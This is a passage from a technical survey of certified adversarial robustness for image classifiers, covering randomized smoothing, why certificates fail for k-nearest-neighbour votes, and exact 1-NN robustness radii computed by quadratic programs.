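Their certificate gives a limit on the combined size of the patterns, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Below that limit, the smoothed model gives the same answer as it would if the training examples had no patterns. Computing the smoothed answer for a neural network requires training many copies, each on data with different noise added. A k-NN classifier has no weights to train, and Weber and colleagues give an algorithm that computes its smoothed answer in polynomial time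 without sampling any noise.

This certificate covers changes to the stored points and gives no radius around the test input, so it cannot replace the certificates discussed so far. It does show that the simple structure of k-NN can make the sampling unnecessary.

### Norms other than the Euclidean

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, and the changes it certifies form exactly a Euclidean ball. An ℓ∞ certificate requires fitting a cube inside that ball. The largest cube in a ball of radius R allows each of the d input values to change by R/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a Euclidean radius of 1 allows each value to change by 4.6 of its 255 steps. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same radius allows about two thirds of a step.

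The Euclidean radius is the best possible, so no other analysis of the same two probabilities can certify a larger cube. However, Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so σ and the radius can grow with the resolution.

Changing the type of noise does not necessarily help. Lee and colleagues work out the radii for uniform noise between −γ and γ on each input value. If the top class has probability p, the ℓ∞ radius is

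2γ − 2γ(1.5 − p)^(1/d).

For p = 0.99, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.98γ with a single input value but only 0.0004γ with 3,072. The radius in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the values, is 2pγ − γ regardless of the number of values, so it is 0.98γ in both cases.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports ℓ1 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise, of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method. The method is also nearly ten times as fast, because it passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the input. However, the radius formula requires a proven lower bound on p_A, and a linear approximation provides one only if its error is also bounded. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from sampling.

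### Certified accuracy for networks

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius is large only if the classifier recognises noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%.

More recent systems remove the noise before classifying the image. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to predict the noise in an image. Carlini and colleagues used one to clean each noisy copy in a single step before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the same proof applies.

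The denoiser never predicts the noise perfectly, and its errors can mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that causes especially harmful errors and train the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives the certified accuracy in per cent at each radius, using the best σ for that radius.

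| Test set and Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues' method, with a fine-tuned classifier | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49 | 68 | 74 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 37 | 59 | 64 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 19 | 39 | 40 |
| ImageNet, 3 | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32 | 48.8 | 54.6 |
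| CIFAR-10, 1 | 22 | 42.8 | 46.6 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their ImageNet figures have a standard error of four to five percentage points, and a difference like 40% against 39% means little. On CIFAR-10 they used 500 images. At radius 0.25, Salman and colleagues had already done better in 2019, reaching 81% with additional training data.

Even so, smoothing is far ahead of the Lipschitz networks at larger radii. At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies 64% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The newer smoothing system can also use a transformer as its ImageNet classifier. But it runs a diffusion model and a classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each image, whereas LipNeXt runs once and has no sampling error.

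Stronger noise still reduces accuracy. When σ rises from 0.5 to 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier drops from 79% to 68% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) similarly concludes that smoothing can certify only against small attacks and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Why the average radius misleads

Many papers on smoothing rank methods by the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can achieve an arbitrarily large average, given enough samples. It gives that answer for every noisy copy of an input, so its certified radius on the inputs it gets right keeps growing as more samples are drawn.

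They compare this constant classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, for two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples it is slightly behind, at 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it leads again. The ranking therefore depends on the number of samples, which has nothing to do with either classifier's quality.

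Improving on easy images also increases the average radius. If p_A rises from 0.99 to 0.999, an image's radius grows from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, which adds as much to the average as raising another image's radius from 0 to 0.76σ. An image with p_A below one half adds nothing, so a method can increase its average by neglecting such images to improve on easy ones.

Sun and colleagues tested this by deliberately training a network to neglect hard images. Partway through training, they discarded images with low p_A and concentrated on the easiest of the rest. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius from 0.562 for plain training on noisy images to 0.760, slightly above the best earlier method. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 68.7% to 59.3%, but certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, so the higher average reflected a real gain at large radii.

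They recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius, as in the table above, or the whole distribution of p_A over the test images. The distribution also lets readers work out the radii for any number of samples.

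## Why the k-nearest-neighbour vote defeats these arguments

Randomized smoothing can certify a k-NN vote because the noise gives each class a score that changes gradually. The other proofs must use the original vote, where each class's natural score is its vote count. These counts change only in whole steps, so they have no Lipschitz constant.

### Order-k cells

Inputs in the same order-k cell share the same k neighbours and so the same labels, which makes the vote constant there.

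Yang and colleagues work out the shape of these cells. Pick any set U of k stored points. An input z has exactly these neighbours if it is closer to each point in U than to each point outside U. For a point x in U and a point x′ outside, this means ‖z − x‖² ≤ ‖z − x′‖². Multiplying out puts ‖z‖² on both sides, where it cancels and leaves

2(x′ − x) · z ≤ ‖x′‖² − ‖x‖².

The condition is linear in z and holds when the input is on x's side of the bisector between x and x′. With k points in U and n − k outside, there are k(n − k) such conditions, and the inputs that meet them all form a convex polyhedron. The input space splits into at most "n choose k" of these convex cells, one for each possible U. With 2,000 stored points and k = 3, there are up to 1.3 billion cells with 5,991 constraints each, although many of these cells are empty because no input has the three points in U as its nearest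 neighbours.

A ReLU network and a k-nearest-neighbour vote both divide the input space into convex polyhedra. The network's scores are continuous across the boundaries, but the vote counts are constant within each polyhedron and jump at any boundary where a neighbour with one label replaces a neighbour with another. The boundaries have no volume, so the gradient of the vote counts is zero almost everywhere.

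### Two unanimous votes

Suppose a classifier stores class A at −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02 and class B at 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, with k = 3. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six points, but the three nearest to any input on the line are always consecutive, so only four of the choices have a cell.

| Inputs | Three nearest points | Votes for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.01 | −1.02, −1.01, −1.00 | 3–0 |
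| −0.01 to 0 | −1.01, −1.00, 1.00 | 2–1 |
| 0 to 0.01 | −1.00, 1.00, 1.01 | 1–2 |
| Above 0.01 | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 0–3 |

Each wall is a bisector, the set of inputs equally far from two training points. For example, the wall at −0.01 is halfway between −1.02 and 1.00, and an input that crosses it from left to right gains 1.00 as a neighbour and loses −1.02.

The inputs −0.02 and −5 both get a 3–0 vote for A, a margin of 3. The answer changes at 0, so the robustness radius is 0.02 at −0.02 and 5 at −5. A formula that uses only the margin would give both inputs the same radius, although the true radii differ by a factor of 250.

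Such a formula could still be correct if it returned a small radius for every 3–0 vote. A radius of 0.01 works in this example, but only because neighbouring points of a class are 0.01 apart. If they were a distance s apart, the outer walls would be at −s and s, and a unanimous vote would guarantee a radius of only s. Because s can be arbitrarily small, a formula that has to hold for every training set can only return zero.

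An input can also have a large radius despite a narrow vote. If the point at −1.02 had the label B, every input below 0 would get a 2–1 vote for A. The input −5 would then have the smallest possible margin but a radius of 5.

### Where each proof breaks

The first three steps of the margin certificate work for any scores, including vote counts. The fourth step needs a Lipschitz constant, and A's vote count has none because it drops from 3 to 2 at a single point. Since L has no upper limit, the certificate cannot guarantee a radius M/(√2 · L) greater than zero.

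Hein and Andriushchenko's local version bounds the slope only inside a ball around the input. If the ball stays inside one cell, the counts can't change and the whole ball is safe. At the input −0.02, this would certify a radius of 0.01, half the true radius. But this requires knowing where the cell walls are, and the vote counts don't give their positions. If the formula were applied anyway, it would divide 3 by 0, because the vote's gradient is zero at almost every input, and would wrongly certify a ball of any size. The theorem excludes this case by requiring scores with continuous gradients.

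The distances do contain some of the missing information. For Euclidean distance, a theorem in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* guarantees that the k neighbours stay the same if the change is smaller than half the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th distances. At −0.02 those distances are 1.00 and 1.02, so the certificate is 0.01. At −5 they are 4.00 and 6.00, so it is 1.00. Both certificates are well below the true radii, but they do distinguish the two inputs.

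**Bounded derivatives.** Raghunathan and colleagues limit how far the rival's lead can rise by bounding its slope along the straight line from the input to the altered input. This relies on the slope adding up to the total change along the line, which is true of a ReLU network but false of a function that jumps. Suppose the input is −0.02 and an attacker can move it by up to 0.05. B's lead starts at −3, jumps at three points and is flat elsewhere, so the formula gives a lead of −3 everywhere within reach, although the lead at 0.03 is +3.

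The curvature formula of Entesari and colleagues fails for the same reason. The gap has zero slope and curvature inside a cell, so the formula predicts that it never closes. The method of Sinha and colleagues also fails, because when the loss jumps, no penalty γ guarantees that the adversary's problem has a single peak.

**Layer bounds.** Bound propagation comes closest to working, because it never uses a slope. One can write the vote as a small network that computes the distance to each stored point, compares the distances in pairs and counts the votes. At −5, the distances to A's points run from 3.98 to 4.00 and those to B's points from 6.00 to 6.02. If the attacker can move the input by up to 0.99, A's distances are at most 4.99 and B's at least 5.01, so the 3–0 vote is certain. At 1.03, the intervals overlap in all nine comparisons between an A point and a B point. The bounds then leave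 every comparison undecided and allow any result from 3–0 to 0–3.

The bounds are still valid, but at about a fifth of the true radius, a tiny increase in the attacker's range makes them useless. Each comparison is a step function, so its range of possible outputs widens all at once.

Linear bounds do better than intervals because each comparison depends only on which side of a bisector the input is on. For an input at −5, they determine all nine comparisons for any move smaller than 4.99, but at −0.02 they do so only for moves smaller than 0.01, the distance to the first bisector. To certify larger moves, a verifier has to split the uncertain comparisons into cases, which amounts to searching the cells.

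Training also can't help in the usual way. Most of the network certificates were tiny until training adjusted the weights to enlarge them, but a k-NN classifier has no weights, so only its stored points can be adjusted. The obvious adjustment is to add adversarial examples with their correct labels, as adversarial training does for networks. When Yang and colleagues tried this with 1-NN, the average change needed to fool the classifier became smaller on eight of nine data sets.

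### Replacing the minimum with a soft-min

One could avoid the jump by replacing the rule with a similar but continuous one. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this for 1-NN to attack it with gradients. Their substitute replaces the minimum distance with a soft-min, which gives every stored point z a weight of exp(−‖z − x‖²) and scores each class by its share of the total weight.

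Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri add a parameter c, so the weights become exp(−‖z − x‖²/c). As c approaches zero, the nearest point has almost all of the weight and the substitute approaches the true rule.

Suppose a classifier stores A at −1 and B at 1. B's share of the weight at x is then

1/(1 + e^(−4x/c)),

a sigmoid whose steepest slope is 1/c. The table gives the resulting margin certificate at x = 0.5, where the 1-NN rule has a true radius of 0.5.

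| c | B's share at 0.5 | Steepest slope | Margin certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.381 |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | Almost 1 | 100 | 0.005 |

A smooth substitute for the k-nearest-neighbour vote has a margin of at most 1, but its slope grows without limit as it gets closer to the actual vote, so the radius it can certify shrinks to zero.

There is a way around this in the two-point case. The logarithm of the ratio between the two shares is 4x/c, and its slope is 4/c. Dividing the logarithm by its slope gives x, the exact distance to the boundary. But 4x is the difference between the squared distances to the two stored points, so the distances give the same certificate without the soft-min.

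As with smoothing, even a good certificate for the substitute would not cover the original rule. In the earlier island example, "dog" is stored at −1 and 1 and "cat" at 0, so the 1-NN rule returns "cat" between −0.5 and 0.5. With c = 1, the dog points together outweigh the cat point once the input is more than 0.41 from the centre. At the input 1, the substitute therefore has a radius of 0.59, while the 1-NN rule switches to "cat" after a move of just over 0.5. A certificate of 0.55 would hold for the substitute but not for 1-NN. With c = 2, the substitute returns "dog" everywhere.

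Someone who uses the soft classifier itself can certify it, as Hein and Andriushchenko did with their Gaussian kernel classifier.

### A missing gradient is not robustness

The substitute is not especially useful for finding the smallest attacks either. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared attacks made through it with the exact smallest changes that would fool 1-NN, using 100 test images that 1-NN classified correctly. On MNIST, the attack's Euclidean change averaged 1.616, while the smallest change averaged 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the averages were 1.264 and 1.128.

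Yang and colleagues found much larger differences when they measured changes in the ℓ∞ norm. Across their nine data sets, the attack through a substitute needed 1.5 to 6.4 times the exact average radius for 1-NN, so judging the classifier's robustness by that attack would have overestimated it by the same factor.

Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one nearest-neighbour model or decision tree often failed to fool another of the same kind, and they suggest this might be simply because these models are not differentiable. Their results for attacks across different kinds of model fit this explanation poorly. The decision tree, which has no useful gradient, was the most vulnerable model, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were made for. The most resistant was the neural network, which has a gradient and misclassified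 between 1% and 38%.

The robustness radius is a distance, and its definition doesn't involve a gradient. If the nearest input with another label is 0.02 away, it is still 0.02 away even when no gradient points towards it. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) similarly warn that defences combining nearest neighbours with a network can "appear falsely robust" under a weak attack.

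The opposite mistake is to treat a classifier as fragile because the usual proofs don't apply to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network on MNIST, letting each pixel value change by up to 0.1. The network misclassified only 1.07% of unaltered images, but an attack raised this to 81.68%, and a standard verifier couldn't rule out 100%. For 1-NN the figures were 3.41% without an attack and 27.06% with the worst possible one, and the latter figure was exact. So the classifier with continuous scores was both less robust and harder to certify. (Networks trained for certification, such as Wong and Kolter's, do far better.)

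For larger k, exact radii usually can't be computed, but attacks seem to be harder. Sitawarin and Wagner stored 2,000 MNIST images of threes and fives. The smallest average change found by any attack they compared was 2.48 for k = 1, 2.97 for k = 3 and 3.09 for k = 5. Only the figure for k = 1 is exact. The others are upper bounds, so they suggest that a larger k helps but don't prove it.

### More data can make the vote more fragile

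Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove how the robustness radius changes as the number of stored points n grows. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the probability that an input at x has label 1. The label is certain only where η(x) is 0 or 1; elsewhere, two identical inputs could have different labels.

Their result for fixed k has three conditions. The inputs must come from a distribution with a density, so that they don't pile up on single points. The label at x must be uncertain, with η(x) strictly between 0 and 1, and η must be continuous near x. Then, at any such x where data can occur, the robustness radius tends to zero in probability as n grows. The proof looks for both answers within an arbitrarily small distance ε of x:

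1. Place m tiny balls within ε of x so that none of them overlap.
2. With enough data, each ball contains at least k stored points. The k nearest neighbours of its centre then lie inside it, so different centres have different neighbours, with independent labels.
3. Let q be the smallest value of η in the balls. At each centre, all k neighbours have the label 1 with probability at least qᵏ. The chance that this happens at none of the centres is at most (1 − qᵏ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.
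4. The same argument works for the label 0. So one centre gets the answer 1 and another gets 0, and whatever the answer at x, a different one is within ε.

If 10% of the labels near x are 0, then with k = 1 it takes 44 balls to have a 99% chance of finding a centre where the vote returns 0. The argument takes about 4,600 balls with k = 3 and about 4.6 billion with k = 9. A larger k delays the collapse, but enough data will still cause it for any fixed k.

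Measuring accuracy does not reveal this problem. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, then as the training set grows, the accuracy of 1-NN approaches 82%, while the share of inputs whose radius exceeds any fixed positive value falls to zero. The radius shrinks because every mislabelled point has its own Voronoi cell, and more data brings such a cell closer to every input.

A fixed k is enough for robustness where labels are certain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that, with enough training data, k-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at x if every input within r of x, along with a small neighbourhood around that region, has the same label with certainty. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports a similar result for 1-NN. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) shows that if classes are more than 2r apart, k-NN becomes accurate and robust at radius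 r as the number of training points n grows, as long as k/n tends to zero.

### How large k has to be

When labels are uncertain, the natural standard is the Bayes optimal rule, which uses the true label probabilities η to give the more likely label at each input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if inputs have d values and k is of order √(dn log n), then as the number of training points n grows, the region where k-NN has robustness radius r approaches the corresponding region for the Bayes optimal rule.

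More exactly, the result uses a margin Δ that shrinks to zero as n grows, and a k of at least a constant times √(dn log n)/Δ. With high probability, k-NN then has radius r at every x for which η stays on the same side of one half, by more than Δ, throughout the areas the k neighbours could come from as the attacker moves the input within r. These areas also shrink as n grows, so if η is suitably continuous, the condition reduces to the Bayes optimal rule having radius r at x.

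The average of k labels at one place is close to its expected value even for moderate k. Robustness requires this to hold simultaneously at every place the attacker can reach, which takes a larger k. When k is large enough, the averages are close to their expected values in all balls that contain k stored points, so the vote matches the Bayes optimal answer throughout the attacker's range.

For 50,000 images of 784 pixels, √(dn log n) is about 20,600, ignoring constant factors. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri say such values are too high to use in practice and leave open whether they are necessary.

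Later work suggests that k can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, use a slightly different standard, in which the region to defend around an input is larger where the classes are further apart. They prove that k-NN meets this standard in the limit if k grows faster than log n while k/n tends to zero. They also show that growth no faster than log n is not enough, using a counterexample with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x.

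The logarithm arises because the vote has to be right everywhere at once. In a fixed dimension, the number of different neighbour sets grows like a power of n, while the chance that any one set has a misleading majority falls exponentially with k. This fall outweighs the growth in the number of sets only if k grows faster than log n. At n = 50,000, log n is only about 11, but a theorem about the limit doesn't determine which k a particular data set needs.

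Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's error under attack with the Bayes optimal rule's error without an attack. The difference is at most the sum of two terms and at least half that sum. The terms are the classifier's extra error on unaltered inputs and the probability that an attacker can change its answer. For 1-NN with 10% label noise, the extra error approaches only 0.08, but the probability of a changed answer approaches 1 at any positive attack radius.

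This decomposition holds for every two-class classifier, however often its output jumps from one class to the other. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume that η, which describes the data, is smooth when they derive the best achievable error rates, but they don't assume that the classifier is smooth.

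## Certifying the single nearest neighbour from distances

With k = 1, the classifier can measure the distance from the input to the nearest stored point of each class, and pick the class with the smallest distance, instead of counting votes. This gives the same answers as the 1-NN rule, but the distances change gradually with the input, so the simplest of the neural-network proofs applies to them.

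### Half the gap between two distances

Suppose an input is at distance d from the nearest stored "cat", and an attacker moves it by t. By the triangle inequality, that cat is now at most d + t away. If another cat is now the nearest, it is even closer, so the distance to the nearest cat has grown by at most t. The same argument for the reverse move shows that this distance has shrunk by at most t. The distance to a set of points is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1, however many points the set has and wherever they lie.

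When the nearest cat changes, the old and new ones are equally far from the input. The distance to the nearest cat has a kink there, like the ReLU at zero, but it doesn't jump.

Now let b be the distance from the input to the nearest stored point of the winning class, and a the distance to the nearest stored point of any other class. A move of length t raises b by at most t and lowers a by at most t. The answer therefore stays the same as long as t is less than

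(a − b)/2.

This is a margin certificate in which each class's score is the negative of its distance from the input. With two classes, the pair of scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, and dividing the margin by √2 · √2 gives the same formula. Nobody has to estimate the constant or train the classifier to keep it small.

For example, suppose the input is at (0, 0), and the classifier stores two points of the winning class, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one point of another class, at (3, 0). Then b = 1 and a = 3, so the certificate is 1.000. The theorem in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* compares the nearest and second-nearest points regardless of their labels. It certifies nothing here, because those two points are equally far from the input.

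The proof relies only on the triangle inequality, so it also works for strings of text compared by edit distance, as long as we also measure the attacker's change by edit distance.

### An idea older than adversarial examples

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, connected 1-NN with Lipschitz functions nine years before the first papers on adversarial examples. They wanted to extend support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, to data that come with distances but no coordinates. Their method looks for the function f with the smallest Lipschitz constant L that is at least 1 at every stored point of one class and at most −1 at every stored point of the other. If s is a point on the decision boundary, where f is zero, then for any stored point x

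1 ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| ≤ L · (distance from x to s).

Every stored point is therefore at least 1/L from the boundary, which certifies the training data. They also proved that the 1-NN rule is one solution to this problem, an observation that *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) calls "simple but powerful".

Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, give a formula for a whole family of such functions, and *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) points out that one member of the family classifies exactly as 1-NN does. Written out, that member is

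f(x) = (d₋ − d₊)/ρ, cut off at 1 and −1.

Here d₊ and d₋ are the distances from x to the two classes, and ρ is the smallest distance between two stored points with different labels. The Lipschitz constant of f is 2/ρ. Dividing |f(x)| by this constant again gives half the difference between the two distances, up to a maximum of ρ/2 because of the cut-off.

Gottlieb and colleagues wanted to bound the error on new inputs, and none of this work was about attacks. A small L helps bound that error because it rules out very convoluted boundaries. Finding the exact nearest neighbour can take time proportional to the number of stored points, so they used a faster approximate search, which may return a point up to 1 + ε times as far away as the true nearest one. Dividing the other-class distance by 1 + ε before taking the gap keeps the certificate valid for 1-NN. In the example above, with ε = 0.1,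 the certificate could fall from 1.000 to 0.864.

### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used the half-gap argument to ask whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier compares each input with every possible member of every class and picks the class of the nearest one. An input that belongs to a class is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. The classifier therefore labels every such input correctly, with a robustness radius of at least r.

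They then measured the distances between classes in four image collections, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
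|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues first removed three of the 73,257 training images from SVHN, two of which were copies of one picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual attack size. They conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of the training methods rather than the data.

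The imaginary classifier is not 1-NN, as they point out, because 1-NN uses only the stored examples, and a new photograph of a cat can be far from every stored one. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports that 1-NN with Euclidean distance classifies only 35.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If the classes are separated, a robust and accurate classifier exists, but 1-NN needs enough stored points to come close to it.

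*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* works out how many are enough. Suppose again that the classes are 2r apart, and that every possible input has a stored point of its own class within a distance s. After an attacker moves an input by ε, that stored point is at most s + ε away, while every point of another class is at least 2r − ε away. The 1-NN answer is therefore still correct if

s ≤ 2(r − ε).

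With r = 1 and ε = 0.5, the stored points may leave gaps of up to s = 1.

The paper compares this with an idealised form of adversarial training, which guarantees the right answer only within a distance r of each training point. This covers the attacked input only if s + ε is at most r, so s can be no more than 0.5. Halving s takes many more points when the data vary in many directions. For two classes that form parallel flat sheets of dimension k, the idealised training needs more points than 1-NN by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2). But the number 1-NN needs also grows exponentially with k, which may be why 50,000 photographs are too few for CIFAR-10.

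### Measuring to the bisector

The half-gap certificate allows for an attacker who moves straight away from one stored point and straight towards another at the same time. That is possible only if the input lies on the line segment between them. With Euclidean distance, one can instead measure how far the input is from the bisector of the two points, which is flat. If the input is at distance b from a stored point of the winning class and a from a stored point of another class, and the two stored points are c apart, the distance to their bisector is

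(a² − b²)/(2c) = (a − b)/2 · (a + b)/c.

The first factor on the right is half the gap. The second is at least 1, because the triangle inequality gives c ≤ a + b. Voráček and Hein use this to prove that measuring to the bisector never gives a smaller certificate than half the gap.

With many stored points, the attacker has to bring the input at least as close to some other-class point xⱼ as to every point xᵢ of the winning class. That means reaching or crossing the bisector between xⱼ and each xᵢ, including the farthest of these bisectors. The attacker can choose which xⱼ to aim for, so the certificate of Wang, Liu and colleagues is the smallest of these farthest distances:

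minⱼ maxᵢ (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖),

where z is the input and negative values count as zero. In the example, both points of the winning class are √10 from (3, 0), so both bisectors are (9 − 1)/(2√10) = 1.265 from the input. The certificate rises from 1.000 to 1.265.

The improvement is much larger when the stored points are closer to each other than to the input. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the only stored point of its class is at (10, 0), and the only other stored point is at (10, 2). Its distances to them are 10 and 10.198, so half the gap is 0.099. The bisector is the horizontal line at height 1, so the true robustness radius, the distance from the input to that line, is 1.

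The same can happen with real data. For a classifier that Voráček and Hein trained on MNIST, the half-gap certificate averaged 0.39, the bisector certificate 1.86, and the exact radius 1.99.

### The exact radius as a quadratic program

In the first example, the bisector certificate of 1.265 is still too low. The closest point on one of the two bisectors is (1.2, −0.4). An input moved there is 1.84 from both (3, 0) and (0, 1) but only 1.34 from (0, −1), so the winning class still wins. To change the result, the attacker has to move the input past both bisectors.

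Wang, Liu and colleagues find the exact radius by solving one problem for each stored point xⱼ of another class. They look for the smallest change δ that brings the input at least as close to xⱼ as to every xᵢ of the winning class:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every i.

The squared terms in δ cancel, as they do for order-k cells, which leaves the linear conditions

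(xⱼ − xᵢ) · δ ≥ hᵢ, where hᵢ = (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²)/2.

Minimising a squared length under linear conditions is a convex quadratic program. The smallest ‖δ‖ over all choices of xⱼ is the robustness radius. The conditions leave out the stored points of other classes, because the answer still changes if one of those is closer than xⱼ.

In the example, the conditions are 3δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 4 and 3δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 4. Adding them gives δ₁ ≥ 4/3, and the change (4/3, 0) meets both, so the exact radius is 4/3, or about 1.333.

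There is at most one quadratic program per stored point, and each can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole computation takes polynomial time. A ReLU network can have exponentially many linear pieces to search, while 1-NN has only one cell per stored point. Listing all the corners and faces of those cells would take time exponential in the number of dimensions, but solving the quadratic programs doesn't require this.

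Sitawarin and Wagner had earlier proposed the simpler method of searching only along the straight lines from the input to stored points of other classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that the change this method finds can be larger than the smallest one by any factor. In the example with points at (10, 0) and (10, 2), the line from the input to (10, 2) meets the bisector at (5, 1), a distance of 5.1, although moving straight up by 1 also reaches it.

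### Attacks and proofs from the same program

Any δ that meets the conditions for one xⱼ is a successful attack, so it gives an upper bound on the radius. The dual of the program gives lower bounds. Choose a number λᵢ ≥ 0 for each condition, and let v be the sum of the vectors λᵢ(xⱼ − xᵢ). Two facts then hold for every δ that meets the conditions:

1. Multiplying each condition by its λᵢ and adding them up gives v · δ ≥ Σ λᵢhᵢ.
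2. Since ½‖δ − v‖² cannot be negative, ½‖δ‖² is at least v · δ − ½‖v‖².

Together they give

½‖δ‖² ≥ Σ λᵢhᵢ − ½‖v‖²,

whatever the choice of λ. Doubling the right-hand side and taking the square root gives a distance that the attacker must cover to reach xⱼ's side.

In the example, h is 4 for both conditions. Choosing λ = (0.4, 0) makes the right-hand side 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, which gives a distance of √1.6 ≈ 1.265. This is the bisector certificate, which in general uses a single non-zero λᵢ for each xⱼ. Choosing λ = (2/9, 2/9) makes the right-hand side 0.889 and the distance 1.333. This matches the distance of the best attack, which proves that no smaller attack exists.

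A certifier needs a bound for every xⱼ, but it can stop improving λ at any time and the certificate will still be valid. An attacker can find a valid attack by solving the program for just one xⱼ.

Finding the exact radius for an MNIST test image could take about 54,000 programs, one for each stored image of another class. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid nearly all of them by starting with the closest stored images and skipping any whose bisector bound exceeds the size of the smallest attack found so far. This left an average of 2.53 programs per test image. The solutions had only about 50 non-zero λᵢ out of some 7,600. Computing exact radii for 100 test images took 178 seconds.

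On those images the bisector certificate averaged 1.370, or 92% of the exact average of 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 95% of the exact average. Attacks on MNIST found by solving only the program for the closest other-class image averaged 1.530, less than 3% above the exact average. Attacks that moved in a straight line towards a nearby image of another class averaged 1.851.

### When the norms differ

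If the classifier uses Euclidean distance but the attacker's change is limited in the ℓ∞ or ℓ1 norm, the conditions stay linear and a linear program replaces the quadratic one. Only the denominator of the bisector formula changes, and for the ℓ∞ norm it becomes twice the sum of the absolute differences between the two stored points. In the first example the formula gives 8/(2 · 4) = 1.000, while the exact ℓ∞ radius is again 1.333.

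If the classifier itself uses another norm to find the nearest point, the squares no longer cancel and the bisectors are no longer flat. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard it is to compute the exact radius for each combination of norms when input values lie between 0 and 1.

| Norm that picks the nearest point | Change measured in ℓ1 | Change measured in Euclidean norm | Change measured in ℓ∞ |
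|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Euclidean | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For the bottom row, they encode 3-SAT much as Katz and colleagues did for ReLU networks. Input values of 0 and 1 stand for false and true. One other-class point is always at least 2 away from the input. Each condition, such as "a or b or c", becomes a stored point of the winning class that is at most 2 away, and exactly 2 away only if the condition holds. The other-class point can tie for nearest only if every condition holds, so deciding whether an attack exists would solve the 3-SAT problem.

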